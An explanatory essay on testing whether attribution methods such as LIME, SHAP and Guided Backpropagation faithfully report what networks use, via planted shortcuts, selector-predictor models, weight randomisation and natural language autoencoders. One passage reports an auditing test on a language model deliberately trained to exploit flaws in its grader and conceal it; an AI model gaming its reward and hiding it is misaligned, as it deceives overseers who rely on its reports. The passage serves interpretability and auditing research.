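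In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether accurate models use the evidence people expect. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and trained networks to name the garment. They also added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background associated with each garment, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. With ten kinds of garment, a random shortcut would match in 10%.

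They compared two ways of using the marked evidence, which here was the exact outline of the garment. One changes the training images, for example by adding copies that show only the garment. The other constrains the explanation, by penalising attribution outside the garment or pushing the attribution map to match the outline. They then measured four things separately. (*Fidelity* is their word for faithfulness.)

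| Property | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Accuracy on new images with random shortcuts |
| Reliance | Accuracy on the garment alone, minus accuracy on the shortcut alone |
| Plausibility | Share of the attribution that falls on the garment |
| Fidelity | Whether removing the highest-ranked pixels changes the prediction sooner than removing the lowest-ranked ones |

Training on the garment alone improved robustness most, by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. It worked best when the shortcut was a square or a background, which can be cut away. It worked less well for the tint, which also covers the garment. Constraining the explanation raised plausibility by up to 14 points on average, but raised robustness by at most 1.6 points.

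The gain in plausibility also depended on the explainer. The constraint acted on Saliency maps during training, and plausibility rose most clearly for Saliency and its close relatives, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The gains were weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image. If the networks had switched to relying on the garment, one would expect clear gains for all six explainers.

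Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that fidelity can't be inferred from robustness, reliance or plausibility. When the background matched the garment in 95% of training images, training on the garment alone made the network more robust and more reliant on the garment, but fidelity fell for all six explainers. When the coloured square matched the garment equally often, a combination of methods improved robustness, reliance and plausibility, but fidelity still fell. They suggest that the explanations had shifted towards the garment more than the network had.

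There may also be a duller reason. Their fidelity score is

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(B_i-T_i),\qquad w_i=\Bigl(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Bigr)^3$$

Here $n$ is the number of removal steps. $T_i$ is 1 if the prediction stays the same through the first $i$ removals from the top of the ranking and 0 if it doesn't, and $B_i$ is the same for removals from the bottom. The weight $w_i$ shrinks quickly, so early steps count most. Suppose there are 20 steps, and removals from the bottom don't change the prediction until the last one. If a network relies on a small square, a perfect explainer ranks the square first, so the first removal changes the prediction and the score is 5.5. If a network relies on a whole garment and its prediction doesn't change until the fifth step, a perfect explainer scores 2.3. The score can therefore fall because the network now uses evidence spread over more pixels, even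 if the explanation is no less faithful.

This doesn't make plausibility a substitute for faithfulness. An explainer that correctly highlights the coloured square for an unguided network is faithful but looks implausible. Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that the study's images are much simpler than natural ones, but that simplicity allowed them to measure reliance on the shortcut without an explainer.

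### Plausibility and faithfulness

When a model uses the expected evidence on every input, a faithful explanation will also look plausible, and human judgements can stand in for ground truth. When it uses the expected evidence on only some inputs, the reliability of those judgements depends on which explainers are being compared. Suppose one explainer is perfectly faithful, while another is biased towards sensible-looking evidence and names the expected evidence on 90% of the inputs where the model uses it and on 60% of those where it doesn't. If $p$ is the share of inputs on which the model uses the expected evidence, the faithful explainer scores $p$ and the biased one scores $0.9p+0.6(1-p)$. The biased explainer scores higher whenever $p$ is below about 86%, so the test would favour it even if the model used the expected evidence on five inputs out of six.

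Plausibility still matters because even a short, faithful explanation can leave out what a reader needs. In a fact-checking example from Sun, the highlighted words include "Rodney" and "California", but separate highlights can't show that the model matched a name in the claim with the same name in the evidence. Sun also warns that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence in a model. A tester can address both concerns by checking faithfulness first, then asking people which of the explanations that pass they can understand.

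### Settling the question for one model

An experiment on a given model can show whether it uses the expected evidence. The tester changes one feature, keeps the rest of the input as similar as possible, and records the output. For "Kolstad", the tester would replace the surname with one that is equally common in every newsgroup and check whether the network's score for electronics falls. If it does, LRP correctly marked the name. If the score doesn't change over many such posts, the annotator's omission of the name looks much more justified.

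The intervention must be independent of the explainers under test, so it can't rely on an explainer's own heat map or share an explainer's weaknesses. If the tester and LIME both delete words, for example, their results may agree only because the network reacts badly to the broken sentences left behind. Replacing the surname avoids this problem by keeping the sentence intact.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that nobody can tell from a model's answer alone whether it used the image, and compares answers with and without the image. But if the image and another source are each enough to give the answer, like the beak and tail of some artificial birds, removing the image won't change the answer even if the model used it. The tester would also have to change the image so that it supports a different answer, and see which source the model follows.

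The result applies only to the features and model tested, as the difference between BERT and RoBERTa shows. When testers can run such experiments, they can use the results instead of human expectations as the reference answer. But if nobody can cleanly edit a feature, such as a lesion in a chest X-ray, the assumption that the network uses it is still a guess.

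## Whether results on simple models carry over to real networks

A tester can sometimes identify a few of the features that influenced a large network's output, even though nobody knows all of them. That is enough to show that an explainer has made a definite error, such as ranking a word the network ignored above one that changed its output. Several tests do this on networks much closer to those in use than a decision tree is. Their results are also evidence about whether success on a readable model is a reason to trust an explainer on other models.

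### A network that picks its own words

Camburu and colleagues built their test around a *selector-predictor model*, a network that first picks some features and then predicts from those alone. They used a design by Lei and colleagues in which the selector processes the whole review and keeps every word to which it gives a probability of at least 0.5. The predictor receives only those words and returns a rating between 0 and 1. Training adjusts both parts together to match the reviewers' ratings, without labels for which words are important, and penalises the selector for picking many words or scattered ones.

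They trained three of these networks, one each for appearance, aroma and palate, on BeerAdvocate, a collection of about 100,000 beer reviews. In the reviews they eventually used, the networks selected an average of 9 to 17 words out of roughly 145. It seems obvious that the other words had no effect, since the predictor never received them.

Unfortunately, the two parts can develop a code. Camburu illustrates this with an imaginary network that works as follows:

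1. If the review contains "very good", select only "very" and return 1.
2. Otherwise, if it contains "not good", select only "not" and return −0.8.
3. Otherwise, if it contains "good", select "good" and return 0.8.
4. Otherwise, select nothing and return 0.

In the first two cases "good" is essential, but the network doesn't select it. Selecting "very" has become a signal for "very good". (The zero in Ellinson and colleagues' café example, which came to mean "warm", was a signal of the same sort.)

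To rule this out, Camburu and colleagues run the network again on the selected words alone and keep the review only if it selects exactly the same words. Let $S$ be the selector and $P$ the predictor. Then

$$S(S(x))=S(x)\;\Rightarrow\;P(S(S(x)))=P(S(x))$$

The first term on the right is the network's rating of the selected words alone, and the second is its rating of the full review. So if the selection stays the same, deleting all the unselected words at once leaves the rating unchanged. The imaginary network fails this check. Given only "very", it selects nothing and returns 0 instead of 1, so the tester would discard the review.

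The selected words also need to be sorted by relevance, because the selector may keep a "the" or an "a" just to make a phrase continuous. Camburu and colleagues remove the selected words from the predictor's input one at a time, and call a word clearly relevant if the rating changes by at least 0.1. That difference is a meaningful one because the reviewers' own ratings rise in steps of 0.1 on this scale. They discard reviews with no clearly relevant words, and most of the remaining reviews have only one or two.

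### The explainers' errors

An explainer makes an error in this test if it ranks an unselected word above a clearly relevant one. The test produces three scores: how often an unselected word ranks first, how often at least one unselected word ranks above a clearly relevant word, and the average number of unselected words ranked above the lowest-ranked clearly relevant word.

| Aspect | Explainer | Unselected word first | At least one misranking | Average number misranked |
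|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | LIME | 4.24% | 24.39% | 7.02 |
| Appearance | Kernel SHAP | 4.74% | 16.81% | 1.16 |
| Appearance | L2X | 6.58% | 28.85% | 3.54 |
| Aroma | LIME | 14.79% | 32.08% | 12.74 |
| Aroma | Kernel SHAP | 4.24% | 13.53% | 0.83 |
| Aroma | L2X | 12.95% | 31.61% | 4.41 |
| Palate | LIME | 2.92% | 13.93% | 3.48 |
| Palate | Kernel SHAP | 2.65% | 9.20% | 9.25 |
| Palate | L2X | 12.77% | 29.83% | 3.70 |

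LIME puts an irrelevant word first in up to 14.79% of reviews, L2X in up to 12.95% and Kernel SHAP in up to 4.74%. All three are still far better than guessing, because about nine words in ten are unselected and a random ranking would put one of those first about nine times in ten.

The average of 9.25 misranked words for Kernel SHAP on palate is almost certainly a mistake. Only 9.20% of those reviews contain any misranking, so each of them would need about 100 misranked words on average. The standard deviation would then have to be at least 29, but the reported value is 9.70. A misplaced decimal point would explain the error, and Kernel SHAP would then have the lowest average on all three aspects.

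In one palate review that illustrates explainer error, the network selected only the word "gorgeous". In the thesis version of the example, LIME gave this word almost no weight, and L2X left it out of its top five, which included "mouthfeel", "lacing", "and" and a comma. A human judge might well have approved of "mouthfeel", since palate includes how a beer feels in the mouth.

L2X looks for selective explanations, the kind this test is about, yet it did worse than LIME and SHAP on most of the scores. Camburu suspects that part of the problem was $k$, the number of words L2X has to pick. The test set $k$ to the average number of words human annotators had highlighted, which was 23, 18 and 13 for the three aspects, while the networks selected about 17, 11 and 9.

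### What the certainty costs

The network and the reviews are real, but the filters removed most of the reviews. For appearance, reselection removed 15.9% of the reviews and the 0.1 threshold removed 73.2% of the remainder, which leaves about 23% (0.841 × 0.268). The same calculation leaves 12% for aroma and 20% for palate.

The reviews that pass the filters are not a random sample either. Each has at least one word that can shift the rating by 0.1 on its own, so the test provides little evidence about reviews in which ten mild remarks together determine the rating. Such reviews may be harder or easier to explain. The reselection filter is also stricter than necessary, because Camburu noticed that the network often selected slightly different words the second time and still returned nearly the same rating. Comparing the ratings directly, with a small tolerance, would probably keep many of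 the 72% of aroma reviews that failed at this stage.

In 2019 Camburu and colleagues wrote that their scores penalised an explainer only for guaranteed errors. Camburu's thesis is more cautious, because deleting all the unselected words together doesn't reveal influences that cancel out. Suppose a good smell and a bad taste both affect a network's rating of a review, but their effects balance and the network selects neither. Deleting both changes nothing, so an explainer that highlights them would be penalised even though both mattered. Camburu suggests also deleting the unselected words one at a time and discarding any review whose rating changes. That would catch many cancellations, but not one in which "amazing" and "awesome" each suffice to offset "horrible" or "awful", because no single deletion would then change the rating.

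The thesis also uses "error" only for selective explanations. An unselected "nice" might be redundant next to "very good", and an additive explainer would correctly give it credit. A tester can look for such words by running the network on the unselected words alone and checking whether the rating differs from that of a blank review. This check is also incomplete, because "nice" may affect the rating only when the selected word "tastes" is present.

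These gaps are narrow, and Camburu thinks that the cancellation problem, at least, will seldom cause an explanation method to be penalized wrongly. Still, because of these gaps, the error rates are strong evidence of failure but not proof in every case.

### Randomising the weights

The beer-review test needs a special kind of network, but Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test that works on any network and requires almost no knowledge of the right answer. They replace the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compare the explanations before and after. This erases what the network learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change.

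Results on simple models did not carry over to real networks for Guided Backpropagation. This method computes slopes backwards through the network and sets the negative ones to zero along the way. Its maps stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Gradient and Grad-CAM passed the same randomisation test. Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient gave mixed results on Inception v3, a large image classifier. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the attributions lost any relation to the original ones almost immediately.

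In a companion test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

The main criticism comes from *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which found that the test's outcome depends on the data. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both Gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced visibly different maps for a random network, so the test did not distinguish between them. Perhaps when an image has a single prominent object, an explainer highlights it whatever the network's weights are, because there is little else to highlight.

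Passing the test doesn't prove much, because an explainer that used the weights only to generate random numbers would pass easily. Camburu and colleagues reasonably describe the test as a filter for a basic requirement and consider their own more demanding, but theirs can't be run on Inception v3.

### Pasting objects into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) set out to find which of two features mattered more without needing to know exactly how much either mattered. They cut out ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object appeared equally often in every scene. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Without the objects, the first network's accuracy fell to chance while the second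 lost no accuracy, so the objects mattered more to the first.

They scored explainers in three ways:

- *Contrast between networks.* The pasted object should get more attribution in the object network than in the scene network.
- *Contrast between images.* In the scene network, the object should get less attribution than the piece of scenery it covers.
- *A patch without effect.* They adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it left a network's output almost unchanged. The attribution of that region should then change by less than 10%.

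Grad-CAM did well on all three, while Gradient did well on the last two but poorly on the first. Most of the other methods gave much more attribution to the harmless dog in over 80% of images. Guided Backpropagation's attributions again changed little from one network to another, so it showed the same fault in two quite different tests.

The test with the harmless dog patch has the same weakness as the test with beer reviews. The patch as a whole has no effect on the output, but some of its pixels may raise the output while others lower it. Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions, so even an exact explanation of such a patch could fail the test.

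They discuss whether their results apply to natural photographs. They don't guarantee that a method that does well on their tests will also do well on photographs, but they expect a method that fails an easy test to fail harder ones. Carmichael and Scheirer make the same argument for readable models. In both cases the argument can fail, because a harder task is not always harder to explain.

### Planting shortcuts in real datasets

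Pasted objects are only relatively unimportant, but a tester who plants a shortcut can name the features that should rank first. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) begins with a film review for which four explainers disagreed about the word "eastwood". One ranked it highest, one ranked it in the middle and two ranked it lowest. A developer who suspected that the network judged films by the names in them could not have told from these rankings whether it did.

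Their test works like this:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut. It may be one invented token that fixes the label, a token that fixes it only when another token is present, or a pair whose order fixes it.
2. Copy some real examples, insert the tokens at random positions, and set the label by the rule. Add these copies to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one network on the mixed data and another on the original data.
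4. Test both on new examples that all contain the shortcut.
5. Check how many of the explainer's top words are shortcut tokens, and how far down its ranking one has to go to find them all.

Earlier tests with artificial data lacked the fourth step. On three datasets of film reviews and online comments, BERT and LSTM networks trained on mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of the shortcut examples correctly, while those trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. So nothing else in those examples revealed the label, and the networks trained on mixed data must have used the tokens. Their accuracy on the original test sets fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

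For the two-token shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so a strange token alone doesn't mark an example as artificial.

Some of the most popular versions of the explainers did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple did remarkably well on BERT. Results also depended on small choices, such as whether to explain the raw score or the probability. The names "Integrated Gradients" and "LIME" are therefore not quite specific enough to identify what passed or failed a test.

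The weakness of this test is that an invented token that always predicts the label is an unusually strong clue, and a network doesn't need to combine it with anything else. Natural shortcuts are weaker and compete with legitimate evidence. Words like "sleeping" in natural language inference are only mildly predictive, and a network may use them on some inputs and not on others. The tester also knows which token to look for, while a developer who doesn't may overlook the important one among a dozen highlighted words.

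Lee and colleagues' trigger word, "Bumfuzzle", is a shortcut of this kind in a much larger network. The explainers' scores fell sharply on the more lightly trained version of that model, but they point out that all five explainers ranked in the same order on both versions.

### Explanations of a language model's internals

Many recent explainers describe a language model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output, instead of its input. The same difficulty applies to these explainers.

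Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, describe an activation in a few fragments of English. One copy of the language model writes the description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this reward has little to do with whether a description is true.

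Their example is a description with two parts. One links the activation to apologetic words such as "unfortunately", and the other explains it as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The second copy may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. If so, the score would hardly change if the second part were missing or false. An experimenter could tell whether the second part was correct by altering the activation and watching the output.

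As with the selector and predictor, two networks train together, one passes a message to the other, and nothing in the objective stops the message from becoming a private code. According to Šekrst and Geld, the Anthropic researchers looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions and found little sign of one. When the researchers deleted individual claims about the input text, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was noisy. The rate of invented details stayed flat during training.

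The strongest evidence for the method comes from a test on a planted behaviour. Researchers had trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that graded it and to conceal this. An automated auditor using the new explainer found the cause without access to the training data, whereas auditors with older tools had needed it. Because the behaviour was planted, the testers knew the right answer for certain. Šekrst and Geld object that an ordinary model has no planted answer, so nobody can check what the explainer reports in the cases people most worry about, such as deception. Success in this test may therefore not carry over to ordinary models, but the test is still useful, because a tool that failed to find a planted objective would be a poor choice for finding an unplanted one.

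Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the two parts of a description separately, and testing a sample of the claims about an activation's effects by changing the activation. This is already possible for some claims. The Anthropic researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and converted the difference into a change in the activation. The model then ended its line with "mouse" about half the time.

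### Steering as a source of answers

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used interventions to test explainers on internal features. They used a *sparse autoencoder* to rewrite each activation of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, as a combination of a few of 32,768 features. They then trained small classifiers to predict a film review's sentiment from these features, and explained the classifiers with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of Input × Gradient. To get a reference answer for judging these explanations, they strengthened each of 116 features in turn and measured how much the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

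For a classifier with one hidden layer, the three explainers agreed fairly well with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), but much less with the effects measured by intervention. SHAP's correlation was 0.279 with the size of those effects and −0.157 with their direction, the latter not distinguishable from zero. Agreement between explainers is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

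However, SHAP explained the small classifier, while the interventions measured effects on the language model, so the low figures don't show that SHAP failed. The study's other classifier was linear, so its Shapley values were exact, but their correlation with the size of the effects was still only 0.256. Most of that gap must come from differences between the classifier and the language model, or from the intervention. Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately intervened on the language model to find out whether a feature affects the model itself. That is a sensible aim, but the comparison then tests how well the classifier stands in for the language model as well as how well SHAP explains the classifier.

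They also made edits with a known effect. When they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.792, where guessing would score 0.5. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.520. They suspect that a deletion changes many features, each by too little for an attribution to detect. They studied one layer of one small model on one task, and leave open whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

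### Large models with readable parts

If the problem with readable models is their small size, a large one would be an ideal place to test explainers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a candidate, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Just before the output, its activations pass through a layer of named concepts, taken from a library of more than 33,000. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from this layer. On standard benchmarks, the model comes within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

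A tester could use the exact sum as a reference answer for explainers that assign credit to internal concepts, much as Carmichael and Scheirer used the parts of an additive model. Steerling-8B's training could also help with tests that delete words. Because the model learns by filling in masked words, a blank is a normal input, and a low score after a deletion is less likely to result from a broken sentence.

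But the sum covers only the last step. A transformer about as hard to read as any other turns the input words into concepts, so Steerling-8B provides no ready answer against which to check the scores LIME or SHAP gives to words. Part of each prediction also bypasses the named concepts, through a channel for whatever the library doesn't cover. And a concept labelled "medicine" might carry information about something else, as "very" did for "good". Madsen and colleagues report that larger models send more of each prediction through the named concepts, which would make them better test models.

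### Evidence on transfer

In 2016, LIME recovered over 90% of the words that readable classifiers used. On the beer reviews, it put an irrelevant word first in up to 14.79% of cases and misranked at least one in 14–32%. These results are consistent with the decline that Camburu and colleagues predicted, but also with no change, because the figures measure different things. An explainer that always put an irrelevant word first, followed by all the right ones, could have perfect recall and a 100% error rate. The texts, tasks and reference answers also differed.

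Lee and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison, because they ran the same explainers on hand-built networks and on trained ones with three hidden layers, and scored them the same way. The table shows the mean squared errors for three behaviours: cancellation, interaction, and a rule under which any one of several features is enough.

| Explainer | Cancellation: hand-built | Cancellation: trained | Interaction: hand-built | Interaction: trained | Either: hand-built | Either: trained |
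|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.000 | 0.033 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.352 | 0.180 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
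| LIME (lasso) | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.059 | 0.068 |

The size of an error on a hand-built network poorly predicts its size on a trained one. Input × Gradient's error fell from 3.287 on the hand-built network to 0.066 on the trained one under the "either" rule, but its score on interaction went from perfect to one of the worst. The explainers' ranking carries over somewhat better, with rank correlations of about 0.5 for cancellation and interaction and 0.8 for the "either" rule. With only seven explainers, a correlation of 0.5 could easily be due to chance. Some of the measured error on trained networks may come from the reference answers, because those networks only approximate the intended rules.

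Whether Kernel SHAP or LIME does better depends on the test. Kernel SHAP did better on Carmichael and Scheirer's additive models, and in Camburu's test it misranked words in fewer beer reviews on all three aspects. LIME did better on the trigger word and on Lee and colleagues' cancellation networks, both hand-built and trained. The networks could be the reason, but so could the scores or the settings. For example, Kernel SHAP's estimates get worse when it has too few perturbed copies of the input, and Camburu gave both explainers 10,000 for each review.

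The evidence that results carry over is better for gross faults. Guided Backpropagation proved insensitive to the network in tests with randomised weights and again in tests with pasted objects. A fault that follows from how a method works, such as LIMSSE's inability to connect words more than six apart, should appear on any network where that limitation matters. An error rate such as 14.79% has no such explanation, so there is little reason to expect the same rate on another network.

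### The missing experiment

None of these studies runs the same explainers, with the same settings and scores, on models that range from fully readable to fully realistic. Such an experiment now looks feasible. Bastings and colleagues' invented tokens could supply the reference answer for every model, because almost any text classifier can learn them. A tester could plant the same tokens in one set of film reviews, then train a decision tree, a logistic regression, a selector-predictor model, BERT and a current language model on it. The tester would then confirm that each model follows the tokens and that an identical model trained without them does not. Each explainer's score could be the share of reviews in which it ranks some other word first.

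If the errors rose steadily from the tree to the language model, Camburu and colleagues would be right that simple models make explainers look more accurate than they are on real networks. If the explainers also kept the same ranking, tests on simple models would still be good for choosing between methods, though not for estimating how often the chosen one is wrong on a real network.

The hard part would be keeping the reference answer equally sound at every step. A decision tree can ignore every word except the planted token, but a large language model that still has its general abilities probably can't, as the lighter version of the "Bumfuzzle" model suggests. Some of the explainer's apparent errors would therefore be correct reports of other influences. The tester would have to measure those influences separately, for instance by swapping ordinary words for similar ones and recording the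 change in output, before attributing an apparent error to the explainer.
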